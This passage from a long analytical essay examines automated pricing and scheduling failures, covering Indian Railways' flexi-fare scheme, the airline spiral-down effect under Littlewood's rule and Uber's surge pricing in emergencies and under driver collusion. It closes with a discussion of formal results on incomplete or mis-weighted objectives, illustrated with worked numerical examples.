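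The evidence on flying is mixed too. On 13 routes, counted in both directions, a flight booked one to four months ahead was cheaper than AC 2-tier in 17 to 19 of the 26 cases. Between September 2016 and July 2017, premier trains from Delhi to Thiruvananthapuram carried 14% fewer passengers in AC 2-tier and 3-tier than a year earlier, while airlines carried 46% more. But airlines gained passengers in all 26 cases, including 269,000 from Delhi to Mumbai, where the trains lost none. Air travel in India was growing anyway, so only part of the increase can have come from the railway. The fares are better evidence, because on many routes the rule had made the train more expensive than a faster alternative.

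The extra 5.52 billion rupees is net of the fares that the premier trains lost, but it leaves out two side effects of the scheme. If the auditor was right, the slower trains became more crowded for the passengers already using them. People on the waiting list could also pay 40% or 50% extra without knowing whether they would get a berth.

### The 2018 changes and the scheme since then

The railway revised flexi-fare after the auditor's report reached parliament in July 2018. The Ministry of Railways' *Flexi Fare System* (2019), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists the changes, which applied to journeys from 15 March 2019. The railway dropped the scheme on 15 trains, suspended it on 32 more during February, March and August, and lowered the maximum fare to 1.4 times the normal fare in every class.

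The railway also introduced larger discounts. If a class was less than 60% full four days before departure, the railway took 20% off the last fare until the class was 70% full, and then 10% off until it was 80% full. On a half-empty train to Mumbai, the AC 3-tier fare in the example above would drop from 2,279 rupees to 1,823, which is still 12% above the normal fare.

Railway sources expected the changes to cost about 1.03 billion rupees and hoped that fuller trains would make up for it, according to Firstpost's *Railways scraps flexi-fare in 15 premium trains* (2018). But from mid-March to the end of June 2019, the trains earned 4.3% more than a year earlier and carried 8.4% more passengers, which means the average fare fell by about 4%. This suggests that some of the old fares had been too high even to maximize revenue. However, demand may have been growing anyway, and the ministry did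 not compare these trains with others whose fares had stayed the same.

The Ministry of Railways has used occupancy to argue that the scheme does not drive passengers away. In 2019 it reported that flexi-fare trains were 81% full in the scheme's first seven months, 84% in 2017–18 and 87% in 2018–19. Its *Flexi Pricing Policy* (2024) put occupancy at 89% in 2019–20 and 93.81% in 2022–23.

By the auditor's count, the premier trains were about 90% full before flexi-fare began. If the two measures are comparable, occupancy took roughly three years to return to that level, and did so only after Indian Railways had partly withdrawn the original rule. Removing 15 of the emptiest trains from the scheme would also have raised the average for the rest. The recovery is therefore better evidence for the revised scheme than for the original.

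The ministry also told parliament in 2019 that occupancy of reserved berths on all trains had risen from 101% to 106% between 2015–16 and 2017–18, and that the railway had therefore lost no traffic overall. That may be right, but we would also expect occupancy to rise if passengers had left the premier trains and crowded into the others.

The Ministry of Railways' *Extension of flexi fare scheme in Rajdhani Shatabdi Duronto till 14.03.2022* (2020) renewed the revised scheme for a year, and in August 2022 the railway minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that he had no plans to change it (Lokmat Times' *No proposal to withdraw flexi fare policy* (2022)). The scheme was still running in December 2025 and supplied about 1.8% of the railway's passenger revenue in 2024–25, according to Lokmat Times' *Railways' revenue via flexi fare, Tatkal, Premium Tatkal 6 pc of total* (2025).

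The railway has since raised normal fares twice, in July 2025 and on 26 December 2025, according to Business Today's *Train fares rose twice in six months* (2026). The Hitavada's *Revised rail fares come into effect* (2025) reports that the second rise added 2 paise (hundredths of a rupee) per kilometre on express trains and covered the base fares of the Rajdhani, Shatabdi and Duronto trains. Flexi-fares rose too because they are multiples of the base fare, so an extra 2 paise becomes 2.8 at the maximum.

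Vaishnaw told parliament in 2026 that the ministry considers competition from other forms of transport when it sets fares (ThePrint's *Vande Bharat operates as distinct passenger service segment with specific fare structure*). Officials can account for this competition when they set the base fare and the size of the steps. Between those decisions, the flexi-fare depends on how full the train is, regardless of what a flight costs that day.

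### Littlewood's rule

An airline's overbooking policy sets how many tickets it sells in total, but the airline also has to decide how many to sell at each price. People who book early tend to want cheap tickets, while those who book late will often pay more. If the airline sells too many cheap tickets, it has to turn away people who would have paid the higher fare, but if it holds back too many seats for them, some will fly empty. The number of seats it holds back is called the *protection level*.

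Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, traces the first mathematical treatment to Littlewood, who in 1972 gave a rule for two fares. Let f₁ be the high fare, f₂ the low fare, and D the number of people who will want a high-fare ticket. Selling a seat cheaply now brings in f₂ for certain. Keeping it brings in f₁, but only if enough high-fare customers come along to need it. The airline should therefore protect one more seat, the ℓ-th, as long as

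> f₁ × P(D ≥ ℓ) > f₂

If the fares are $400 and $200, the airline should protect every seat that has a better than 50% chance of selling for $400. If the cheap fare is $300, it should protect only seats with a better than 75% chance, because it loses more money on each cheap sale it turns down.

The rule works well when one group of customers buys only cheap tickets and books first, and a separate group buys only expensive tickets. D then does not depend on anything the airline does. But many people would buy either ticket and will take the cheaper one if they can get it, so the number who pay the high fare depends on how many cheap seats the airline has put on sale.

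### Three flights in a spiral

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft has 100 seats and two fares, $400 and $200. Ninety people try to book early, in random order. Sixty of them prefer the cheap ticket but will pay $400 if none is left, and the other 30 will pay only $200. Ten more people book late and buy only $400 tickets. For simplicity, the example assumes that flexible customers always get two cheap tickets for every one that goes to customers who will pay only $200.

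The airline doesn't know any of this. It assumes that high-fare demand on the next flight is equally likely to be above or below the last flight's high-fare sales. With these fares, Littlewood's rule then implies that it should protect exactly as many seats as it sold at the high fare on the last flight. It starts by protecting 64 seats, based on an old forecast.

On the first flight, the airline therefore sells 36 cheap tickets, and 24 of them go to flexible customers who would have paid $400. The other 36 flexible customers find the cheap tickets gone and pay the high fare, as do the ten late bookers, for a total of 46 high-fare sales. The airline had protected 64 seats for these customers, so it concludes that it overestimated high-fare demand and protects 46 next time.

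| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | To flexible customers | High-fare tickets sold | Seats filled | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 64 | 36 | 24 | 46 | 82 | $25,600 |
| Second | 46 | 54 | 36 | 34 | 88 | $24,400 |
| Third | 34 | 66 | 44 | 26 | 92 | $23,600 |
| Eventually | 10 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 100 | $22,000 |

The same 100 people try to book every flight. Their recorded demand for expensive tickets falls only because the airline keeps offering more cheap ones. If the airline sold no cheap tickets, each flight would have 30 empty seats and bring in $28,000.

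The decline could easily look like progress to the airline's managers, because the aircraft gets fuller with every flight and the forecast of high-fare sales gets more accurate. The forecast is off by 18 on the first flight, 12 on the second and eight on the third, and eventually by none.

### What the mathematics proves and what happens in practice

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this cycle of forecasting, protecting seats, selling them and forecasting again. It proves that, under certain conditions, protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue systematically decrease. Whether an airline that uses Littlewood's rule ends up in such a spiral depends on how customers choose, what the airline records and how it updates its forecasts.

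*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, an earlier conference paper by the same three researchers (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), simulates an aircraft with 100 seats and a low fare that is 70% of the high one. On average, 50 customers buy only cheap tickets, 50 buy only expensive tickets and 50 are flexible. The best policy is to protect 95 seats for the high fare. An airline that wrongly believes in two separate groups of 75 would protect 70, which is not a terrible mistake.

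The researchers then let the airline adjust its protection level after each flight, using the high-fare sales it had recorded. In all ten simulated histories they plot, the level fell towards the worst possible value. The airline would have done better to keep its first, mistaken forecast.

More complete records would not necessarily help. Eijken points out that airlines usually have no record of someone who checks their website, finds the fare sold out and leaves, though they sometimes try to correct for this. Kleywegt and colleagues considered an airline that could count every customer seeking the high fare, even those who arrived after the last seat was sold. Its count would still depend on how many seats it reserved for the high fare, because a customer who would have paid that fare but bought a cheap ticket is never counted as high-fare demand.

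There is little evidence from real airlines. Kleywegt and colleagues say only that the effect is "known to some practitioners", and cite a simulation that Boyd, Kambour and Tama presented in 2001. Eijken writes that revenue managers are usually not aware of it. Both claims may be true, but neither source gives a figure for what the spiral has cost an airline. The loss would be hard to measure, because sales records don't show the most that the buyer of a $200 ticket would have paid.

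### Forecasts that include the alternatives

Eijken tested one remedy on EMSRb, a method that extends Littlewood's approach to more than two fares. The modified version accounts for *diversion*, the chance that a customer who can't get a cheap ticket will buy a more expensive one. In simulations, this made the spiral less severe but did not eliminate it. Eijken also warns against making prevention the main goal. An airline that never changed its protection level, for example, could not spiral down but might be stuck with a bad level.

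A more thorough remedy is a *choice model*, which predicts what each customer will buy from a given set of fares. It replaces the single number D with a forecast for each set of tickets the airline might offer. This removes the mistaken assumption behind the spiral, but it works only as well as the model describes customers. Kleywegt and colleagues doubt that any practical model can capture everything customers consider.

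In the three-flight example, the airline already had the data it needed. Cheap sales went from 36 to 54 to 66 while high-fare sales went from 46 to 34 to 26, so for every three extra cheap tickets it sold, it sold two fewer high-fare ones. A straight line through these points correctly predicts 70 high-fare sales if there are no cheap tickets. The airline went wrong by treating the three high-fare figures as repeated measurements of one fixed demand.

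Real sales data are much noisier, since seasons and competitors' fares also change. Once the spiral has ended, the airline offers 90 cheap tickets on every flight, so it can no longer tell from its sales what would happen if it offered fewer. To find out, it would have to restrict cheap tickets on some flights and risk losing money on them.

### A fixed rule and a system that learns

Both systems wrongly treat demand for one product as independent of the others on sale. Flexi-fare raised the price of a berth without accounting for passengers who could fly or take a slower train. An airline in a spiral forecasts sales of expensive tickets without considering how its own cheap tickets affect them.

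Flexi-fare, however, followed a fixed rule, which produced the same error in 2017 as in 2016. The error left berths empty, and an auditor could count them. The railway could then change the rule, though it took more than two years.

The airline's system learns from data that its own earlier decisions have distorted, so each update can make the next decision worse. Similar feedback can arise in ride-hailing, where drivers react to the prices the software sets. Checking the forecasts against sales won't reveal the problem, because the two agree more closely as the feedback continues. An auditor who compared one year's bookings with the next would find fuller aircraft and a slow decline in high-fare demand, and could reasonably blame the market.

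## Uber's surge pricing in emergencies and drivers' responses to it

Uber matches passengers with nearby drivers, who mostly choose when and where they work. It can't order more cars to a stadium when a concert ends, so it raises the fare. This temporary increase, called *surge pricing*, applies when people in an area want more rides than drivers there can provide. The fare comes down again once the shortage ends, often within minutes, whereas Indian Railways' original flexi-fare only went up as berths sold.

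The surge pricing program sets fares based on the numbers of riders and cars in an area. It does not account for why people want to leave the area or why drivers are missing from it, and both omissions have caused problems.

### How a shortage of cars becomes a multiplier

In 2015, Uber's surge pricing multiplied the standard fare by a single number, which riders had to accept before they could request a car, according to Hall, Kendrick and Nosko's *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*. At a multiplier of 1.8, a trip that normally cost $20 cost $36. The higher price is meant to lead some riders to wait or travel another way, and some drivers to come to the area.

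Uber does not publish its formula, but a made-up example shows the principle. Suppose 60 people near a stadium want a ride at the normal fare and only 30 drivers are available. Each increase of 0.1 in the multiplier makes two riders give up and attracts one more driver. The number of riders equals the number of drivers at a multiplier of 2.0, with 40 of each.

| Situation | Riders who give up per 0.1 | Drivers who arrive per 0.1 | Multiplier | Rides |
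| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a concert | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Drivers stay away | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Drivers stay away and riders are desperate to leave | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 30 |

The fare in the last row is twice the fare in the first, yet fewer people get a ride. The price no longer attracts drivers and only determines which riders get the cars.

### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. As people rushed to leave the area, Uber's fares rose to four times their earlier level, according to CNNMoney. KQED cited a report that the minimum fare was briefly A$100, or about US$82. The siege lasted 16 hours, and three people died, including the gunman (IBTimes UK's *Uber apologises for surge pricing during Sydney siege*).

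Uber's Sydney office first defended the prices on Twitter, saying that fares had increased to bring more drivers into the area. After widespread criticism, it offered free rides out of the district and promised refunds. In *An Apology*, published eight days after the siege began, Curran (2014), writing for Uber, said that surge pricing had started automatically and that not stopping it at once was "the wrong decision". In the end, nobody paid to leave the district that Monday, and Uber refunded all the higher fares from earlier in the day.

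Uber's apology describes two mistakes. The program raised fares because it could not distinguish a siege from a busy morning. The staff knew about the siege, as their tweet shows, but they let the increase continue because they thought it would help. Detecting the emergency faster would not have corrected the staff's mistake.

Uber had already accepted that its ordinary pricing was wrong for emergencies. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap prices during any "abnormal disruption of the market", such as severe weather, war or a declared state of emergency. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reported that Uber planned to apply a similar policy across the United States, and that Schneiderman had criticised its prices during Hurricane Sandy. Sydney was evidently not covered when the siege happened five months later, and Uber then promised to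 work on a global policy.

A program can easily apply a price cap, but this cap holds only during an emergency, so someone has to activate it when one begins. A governor can declare an emergency before a hurricane arrives, but a hostage-taking comes without warning.

### Switching surge off by hand

Uber's response to later attacks depended on how quickly its staff heard about them. After a bomb exploded in New York's Chelsea district in September 2016, the company quickly announced that it had turned off surge pricing. Riders still complained of high fares, and Fortune (2016) reported that it was unclear whether they were mistaken or had posted their complaints long after their rides.

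Fortune (2017) reported that Uber suspended surge pricing at about 22:50 during the London Bridge attack of June 2017, nearly an hour after the attack began. Its London manager, Tom Elvidge, said the company had acted as soon as it heard about the attack. Both can be true, because the delay includes the time it takes news to reach someone who can change the prices. Uber refunded all fares for riders in the affected areas.

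By April 2022 Uber had a 24-hour security centre and a policy of capping prices immediately in a major emergency. Fares still spiked after a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station, when the city issued emergency alerts to avoid the area. Davalos (2022), in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*, reported that both companies then turned surge off nearby. Uber also capped prices across the city and offered refunds.

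Uber now has four regional security centres. When staff at one decide a major emergency may have occurred, they may cap prices in the area straight away. The company reviews unintended charges afterwards and works to refund them.

Refunds compensate people who took an expensive ride, but not those who saw the price and decided to walk. Uber could estimate how many people did that, because it records both how many open the app and how many request a car. It has not given such a figure in any of its public statements about these attacks.

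### The Sydney train shutdowns and the "one line of code"

On 8 March 2023 a communications fault stopped Sydney's trains. According to The New Daily (2023), Uber's surge pricing ran automatically from 14:45 until the company added a cap at 15:45. One passenger reported a price of A$216 for a trip that usually cost A$20. Others reported quotes above A$300 for trips of about half an hour, although Uber said its existing limits made some of the reported prices "impossible". Uber blamed the state's transport agency for not telling it about the shutdown, and promised refunds.

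Adam Berry, deputy director of a data science institute at the University of Technology Sydney, said in SBS's *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing* that Uber already had models of what was typical for each time and place. He said the company could fix the problem "forever" by adding one line of code to alert someone when a price reached ten times its usual level.

An alert set at ten times the usual price would have only just gone off for the A$216 fare, and it would have missed the siege, when fares reached about four times normal. A threshold of three would have caught the siege, but it is close to prices on an ordinary New Year's Eve, when New York's multiplier has reached 2.7. Berry's more general suggestion, to flag whatever is unusual for the time and place, works better because a fourfold fare is much more unusual on a Monday morning than just after midnight on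 1 January.

Berry was right that Uber should have had such an alert. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, and a real one might have saved Sydney's commuters most of that hour. "Forever" is too strong, because the staff who receive the alert still have to find out what happened and choose a new price, and in 2014 they had the information and made the wrong choice.

The state government took a different approach. *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* (NSW Government) describes an agreement made later in 2023 that gave Uber's security centre a direct contact in the state's Transport Management Centre. Uber also agreed to keep limiting surge pricing during a disruption until other public transport was available and demand had fallen. The government allowed some surge pricing to remain because it wanted drivers to have a reason to come.

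Countryman reported that Uber fares doubled during a rail dispute in January 2025, even though the price cap was in place. Uber would not disclose the level of the cap, according to Surry Hills News' *Uber Fares Double Amid Train Disruption* (2025). The cap also applied on 14 February, when the railway delayed or cancelled more than 90% of its peak services (Transport for NSW's *Avoid non-essential train travel*).

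On 20 May 2025, an overhead power line broke and fell onto a train near Homebush. The failure disrupted services for two days on a network that carries more than a million passengers a day, according to Transport for NSW's *Independent Rail Review Final Report*. In *Minns fare-free day gift for commuter chaos woeful*, Faehrmann (2025), an opposition politician, complained that passengers had to pay "exorbitant Uber fares" but gave no amounts.

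A doubled fare raises the price of a A$20 trip to A$40, far less than A$216. Uber may have intended this result if it set the cap at about that level to keep drivers coming. Since Uber keeps the cap's level secret, the public can't tell whether the cap failed in January or worked as designed.

### What happened when surge failed

If surge pricing does harm in an emergency, Uber could turn it off and charge the normal fare. Hall and colleagues studied what happened when a technical fault disabled surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes on New Year's Day 2015, from 01:24 to 01:50.

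*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing: A Case Study* compares an outage of surge pricing with a
sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden on 21 March 2015, when surge pricing worked. After the concert, up to four times the usual number of people opened the app. Over 75 minutes, the price multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 and was above 1 for 35 minutes. The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Requests rose much less than app openings because some people saw the price and made other plans. Riders waited an average of 2.6 minutes, and the *completion rate*, the share of requests that ended in a trip, did not fall.

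On New Year's Eve, Uber's surge multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1 when the system failed. Riders quickly took the available cars. Expected waiting times then rose sharply, and the completion rate fell so far that most people who requested a ride did not get one.

Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, Jonathan Hall as head of economic research and Cory Kendrick as a data scientist. Chris Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, was not paid by Uber but relied on its internal data and its staff's help. The three researchers were fairly careful about the concert, noting that drivers might have come even without higher fares because they expected a crowd. The outage is better evidence because its cause was unrelated to demand.

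The completion rate makes surge pricing look better than it is, however, because it leaves out people who see the fare and decide not to request a ride. Suppose 250 people want a ride and there are 100 cars. At a multiplier of 2.7, perhaps only 100 people request one, and the completion rate is 100%. At the normal fare, all 250 request one and the rate falls to 40%, even though 100 people get a ride in both cases.

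The loss was probably larger than this estimate. Hall and colleagues wrote that few rides were completed during the outage. A car that travels further to each passenger makes fewer trips in a night. Some drivers may also have gone home, but the fault that disabled surge stopped Uber from recording how many were working.

Different passengers also get rides at the two prices. At 2.7 times the normal fare, cars go to the people who will pay most, whom Hall and colleagues take to be those who value the ride most. That assumption is reasonable when people have similar incomes. When they don't, what they will pay also depends partly on how much money they have, as Senator Hassan argued about United's cheapest tickets.

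The outage shows that turning off surge pricing is an intervention that can itself harm people, much as a robotaxi can by stopping in traffic. During an attack, people may be in more danger if no cars are available at the normal fare than if they have to pay a high one. This also complicates the choice of a baseline for an impact measure, discussed later.

Uber could also charge riders the normal fare and fund the drivers' surge pay itself. In the concert example, paying 40 drivers an extra $20 each would cost $800 and get ten more people home than paying them the normal rate would, at $80 per extra person. It seems Uber could afford this in a rare emergency, but it works only if drivers are willing to enter the area.

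### Drivers who go offline together

Drivers do not always respond to surge prices as Uber intended. Some create a shortage by turning off their apps at the same time. With fewer cars available, the program raises the fare, and the drivers come back online to collect it. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) notes that drivers from many cities have discussed the tactic in online forums.

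Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, looked for signs of such shortages in Uber's prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they recorded about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, requesting a new price for each route every 2 to 30 seconds. The routes started at 63 airports, 23 convention centres, 12 train stations and 39 other city locations.

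Researchers had no data on how many drivers were online, so they began with Reagan National Airport in Washington, where news reports had described drivers going offline together. They estimated the normal fare from the trip's distance and duration, then subtracted it from the quoted price to isolate the surge. In the evenings, the surge repeatedly jumped to about $10 for some 20 minutes and then disappeared.

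Arriving passengers did not explain the pattern. Schröder and colleagues compared one evening's surge with the number of seats on arriving aircraft and found a correlation of at most 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Uber's premium service might also have surged if a crowd had arrived, but it showed almost no increase on the day they examined.

They then searched the other routes for similar price changes. Normal fares drift slowly with traffic, typically by about 0.3% a minute in the locations they illustrated, while surge can move the price by 5% or more. Some locations, such as Brussels and Johannesburg, had no significant surges. San Francisco had strong but infrequent ones. Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had frequent, strong surges like those in Washington.

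This is good evidence that the Washington pattern exists elsewhere, but weaker evidence of its cause. For example, a trainload of passengers can produce a real spike in demand, and all 12 train stations had fairly strong surges. Schröder and colleagues acknowledged that confirming an artificial shortage may require direct data on drivers, which only Uber has.

### Why going offline can pay

Schröder and colleagues explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. Let D be the average number of customers, between one and two, and S the number of drivers the program can see. When S is less than D, the fare includes a surge:

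> surge = maximum surge × (D − S) ÷ D

Suppose there are two drivers and an average of 1.5 customers, the normal fare is $20 and the maximum surge is $24. If both drivers stay online, there is no surge, and each has a 75% chance of a $20 trip, worth $15 on average. If one goes offline, the surge is $8. The driver who stayed online is certain to get a $28 trip, and the other has a 50% chance of one when he comes back. If both go offline, the fare rises to $44, and each has a 75% chance of a trip when they return together.

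| Average earnings of the first driver | Second driver stays online | Second driver goes offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver stays online** | $15 | $28 |
| **First driver goes offline** | $14 | $33 |

Each driver does best by copying the other. Both would rather go offline together, but a driver who goes offline alone loses a dollar, so each needs some trust that the other will do the same. That trust should be easier to build at an airport, where drivers wait together, than on city streets.

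Small changes to the numbers change the game. With 1.6 customers, going offline pays better whatever the other driver does, so the drivers don't need to trust each other. With 1.5 customers and a maximum surge of only $9, the drivers would earn $21.75 each if both went offline, but either could earn $23 by staying online while the other goes offline. Both therefore stay online and earn $15 each. This is an example of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off.

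Whether Uber can stop drivers from going offline to trigger a surge by lowering the maximum surge depends on how riders respond to prices. Suppose there are two drivers and two customers, and the most each customer will pay is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $100. If the surge can reach $60, so many riders give up that neither driver gains by going offline, but if Uber limits it to $10, most riders stay and both drivers do better by going offline. Schröder and colleagues found the same effect when riders respond to prices. In Washington, the surges continued after Uber limited them following the news reports, and the limit is why the peaks were all about the same height.

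A cap that protects riders in an emergency could encourage drivers to create shortages deliberately on ordinary evenings. Other remedies change drivers' incentives more directly. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews studies that propose bonuses for drivers or a minimum price, so that fares never fall low enough to make drivers leave.

Drivers can also profit from surge pricing by choosing which trips to accept. At a multiplier of 3, a $10 trip earns an extra $20 and a $50 trip an extra $100, before Uber's share, so a driver may reject the short trip and wait for a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, compared multiplying the fare with adding a fixed amount to it. They found that the fixed amount removes a major reason drivers can earn more by rejecting trips. It makes short trips more attractive during a surge, and Uber had begun to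 adopt it by the time Schröder and colleagues collected their data.

### When drivers' pay no longer follows the fare

Surge pricing was supposed to attract drivers by passing the higher fare on to them. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced a system that sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the system's effects using data on more than 1.5 million trips from 258 UK drivers, who had used their legal right to obtain their records from Uber.

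Under the new system, drivers still received 75% of the fare on average, but the median was 71%, and Uber kept more than half on some trips. Uber generally took a larger share of more expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on them. Fares vary for many reasons besides local shortages, so this does not show that drivers lose money during a surge. But a high fare no longer guarantees drivers higher pay, which weakens the usual defence of surge pricing.

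Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting, fell from £22.20 in the year before the new pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' own costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour. Binns and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new pricing from the effects of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Their sample may also include unusually many drivers who already had problems with Uber.

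In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. This slack lets Uber respond quickly when demand rises. IndiGo let its slack disappear because spare pilots cost the airline money. Uber has plenty because its drivers wait unpaid, and one driver told the researchers that having all of them on the road at once costs the company nothing.

Passengers' prices have also become harder to interpret. In March and April 2026, 174 US volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares for *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (Consumer Reports, 2026). All 30 routes tested had at least two groups of prices, and 55 people checking one Kansas City route at the same time saw 29 different prices. The companies said they do not use personal data to set base prices, though they do use it for discounts and promotions.

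Uber disputed that these were the same rides. According to the Miami Herald, Lyft argued that so many volunteers checking a route at once had created artificial demand and inflated the prices. That is plausible, and the effect would be similar to that of drivers going offline together. But it explains high prices better than it explains widely different prices within the same minute, such as the fares of $65.95 and $94.96 that two volunteers received in Florida. If riders in the same place see such different prices, an alert like Berry's also needs a more careful definition of the usual fare.

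The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to explain to drivers the main factors in their automated decisions, including those about pay. This should help drivers plan their work, but drivers who know how surge pricing responds to a shortage can also create one more easily.

Wang and Fielbaum tested a related form of disclosure in a simulation of Manhattan with 500 drivers, each following an AI model that tried to maximise the driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to other areas. When the models were given the platform's rules, the share of offers they declined fell from about 80% to 25%. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7% of its profit if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but nothing if it planned their moves from a demand forecast. The simulated drivers had no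 memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn from experience to go offline together.

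## What was missing in each case

Uber's pricing program could set harmful fares even when it counted riders and cars correctly. Southwest's crew software had a reasonable goal but a false record of where its crews were. The table sorts the failures by where the omission was. Its last column shows whether the system could have predicted the harm from the information and prediction rules it already had, since a program can't avoid a harm it has no way to predict.

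| Where the omission lay | Case | What was missing | Could the system's own world model have shown the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false record of the present | Southwest | Where the crews were | No. It had them in the wrong cities |
| A quantity in the model with no value | IndiGo | Spare crew | Yes. A test run with delays or the new rules would have revealed the shortage |
| A harm priced too low | United | What it costs a passenger to lose a seat after boarding | Partly. It could show who would lose a seat, but not how much that mattered to them |
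| A human concern absent from the model | Netherlands Railways | Monotony and exposure to aggression | Partly. The duties showed the repetition but not the aggression |
| A human concern absent from the model | Uber in the Sydney siege | Why people wanted to leave | No. It covered only riders, cars and fares |
| Other people's reactions | Flexi-fare | Passengers' alternatives | No. It counted only berths sold |
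| Other people's reactions | Spiral-down | Customers who would pay more but buy the cheap ticket | No. It treated high-fare demand as fixed |
| Other people's reactions | Uber's drivers | Drivers who go offline to raise the fare | No. It treated every shortage as genuine |

Some cases could go in more than one row. The monotony case resembles that of IndiGo's spare crew, because the Dutch scheduling program already had the list of routes in every duty, which was all the works council later needed to measure repetition. Accounting for aggression required new data about which lines had the most trouble.

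When the model that a program used lacked the relevant information, somebody often had it anyway. Southwest's crews knew which city they were in, Uber's staff knew about the siege, and an airline's sales records can reveal a spiral to an analyst who compares several flights.

### A theorem about goods that share resources

IndiGo's objective gave no value to spare crews, which used pilots who could have been flying. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to goods that an objective doesn't value but that take resources from the things it does.

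In their model, a person gives instructions to a robot. The state of the world is a list of L quantities, or *attributes*. The person wants more of each, so the utility U, which measures how good a state is for the person, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can't write down everything that matters, so the robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot keeps changing the world to bring that objective as close as possible to its maximum.

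If this process reaches a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it without affecting the objective, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would rise, so the process can't have reached its final state.

A second result is that optimisation will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if the possible states above any given level of utility form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Under some technical assumptions, it is enough that each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows, with the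 gain approaching zero.

### An airline with 100 crews

Suppose an airline has 100 crews. It assigns x of them to flights and keeps y in reserve, so x + y can't exceed 100. The true value of a plan is

> U = x + 8√y

The first few reserve crews are worth a lot and later ones less. The program's objective is x alone, the number of crews flying.

| Crews flying (the objective) | Crews in reserve | True value |
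| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 36 | 112 |
| 75 | 25 | 115 |
| 84 | 16 | 116 |
| 91 | 9 | 115 |
| 96 | 4 | 112 |
| 99 | 1 | 107 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The objective improves in every row. True value also improves at first, because 36 reserve crews are more than this airline needs, but it peaks at 16 and then falls. In the last step, the program gives up a reserve crew worth 8 to gain 1.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that the second result is weaker than it seems. An airline can't have fewer than zero reserve crews, so true value can't fall below 100 here, and the unlimited loss never happens. An airline that started with 81 crews in reserve would gain from the same process, with true value rising from 91 to 100. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although an incomplete objective can do harm even with such a limit.

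Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. Some omitted good must be above its floor today, and every possible state with that good at its floor must be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimisation that runs to the end necessarily leaves people worse off than when it started. The airline with 36 reserve crews meets the condition, because it starts at 112 and no plan without reserves is worth more than 100, but the airline with 81 doesn't. Like the original theorem, this condition concerns where the process ends, not how long it takes.

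### Which cases meet the conditions

IndiGo fits best because its flights and reserves drew on the same pilots, the airline aimed for high utilisation, and its crew buffer fell to zero.

The Netherlands Railways case partly fits. Its planners traded variety for punctuality, which is the right kind of trade-off, but they did it in one step, with a rule about which depots could work which trains. Aggression fits less well, because the total amount stayed the same and the plan only concentrated it in fewer depots.

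Most of the other cases fail the conditions for different reasons:

- **Southwest:** The theorem assumes that the robot can actually reach the states it aims for. With a false record of its crews, Southwest could have had a perfect objective and still have produced plans that nobody could carry out.
- **The Sydney siege:** Uber's program pursued the same goal as on any other morning. The circumstances changed, not the amount of optimisation.
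- **Flexi-fare:** The railway's program followed a fixed list of price increases and did not search for anything better.
- **Spiral-down:** The airline loses revenue, which is its stated objective. The theorem concerns systems that succeed at their stated objective and damage something else.
- **Uber's drivers:** The harm comes from people who respond to the program for their own benefit. Neth lists strategic interaction and uncertainty among the things the model leaves out.

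United is harder to classify because it did assign a cost to refusing a passenger, in compensation and lost business, but set it too low for someone already seated. More recent work covers this kind of error.

### When the objective includes everything at the wrong price

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that include every good people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They found that some objective of this kind will lead to a terrible state if and only if there is one on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which one good can increase only if another decreases.

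In the airline example, every plan that uses all 100 crews is on the frontier. Suppose the airline adds reserves to its objective with a constant weight of 0.9 per crew, while a crew on a flight counts as 1. The program still keeps no reserves. If the weight is 1.1, the program puts all 100 crews in reserve and flies nothing, for a true value of 80.

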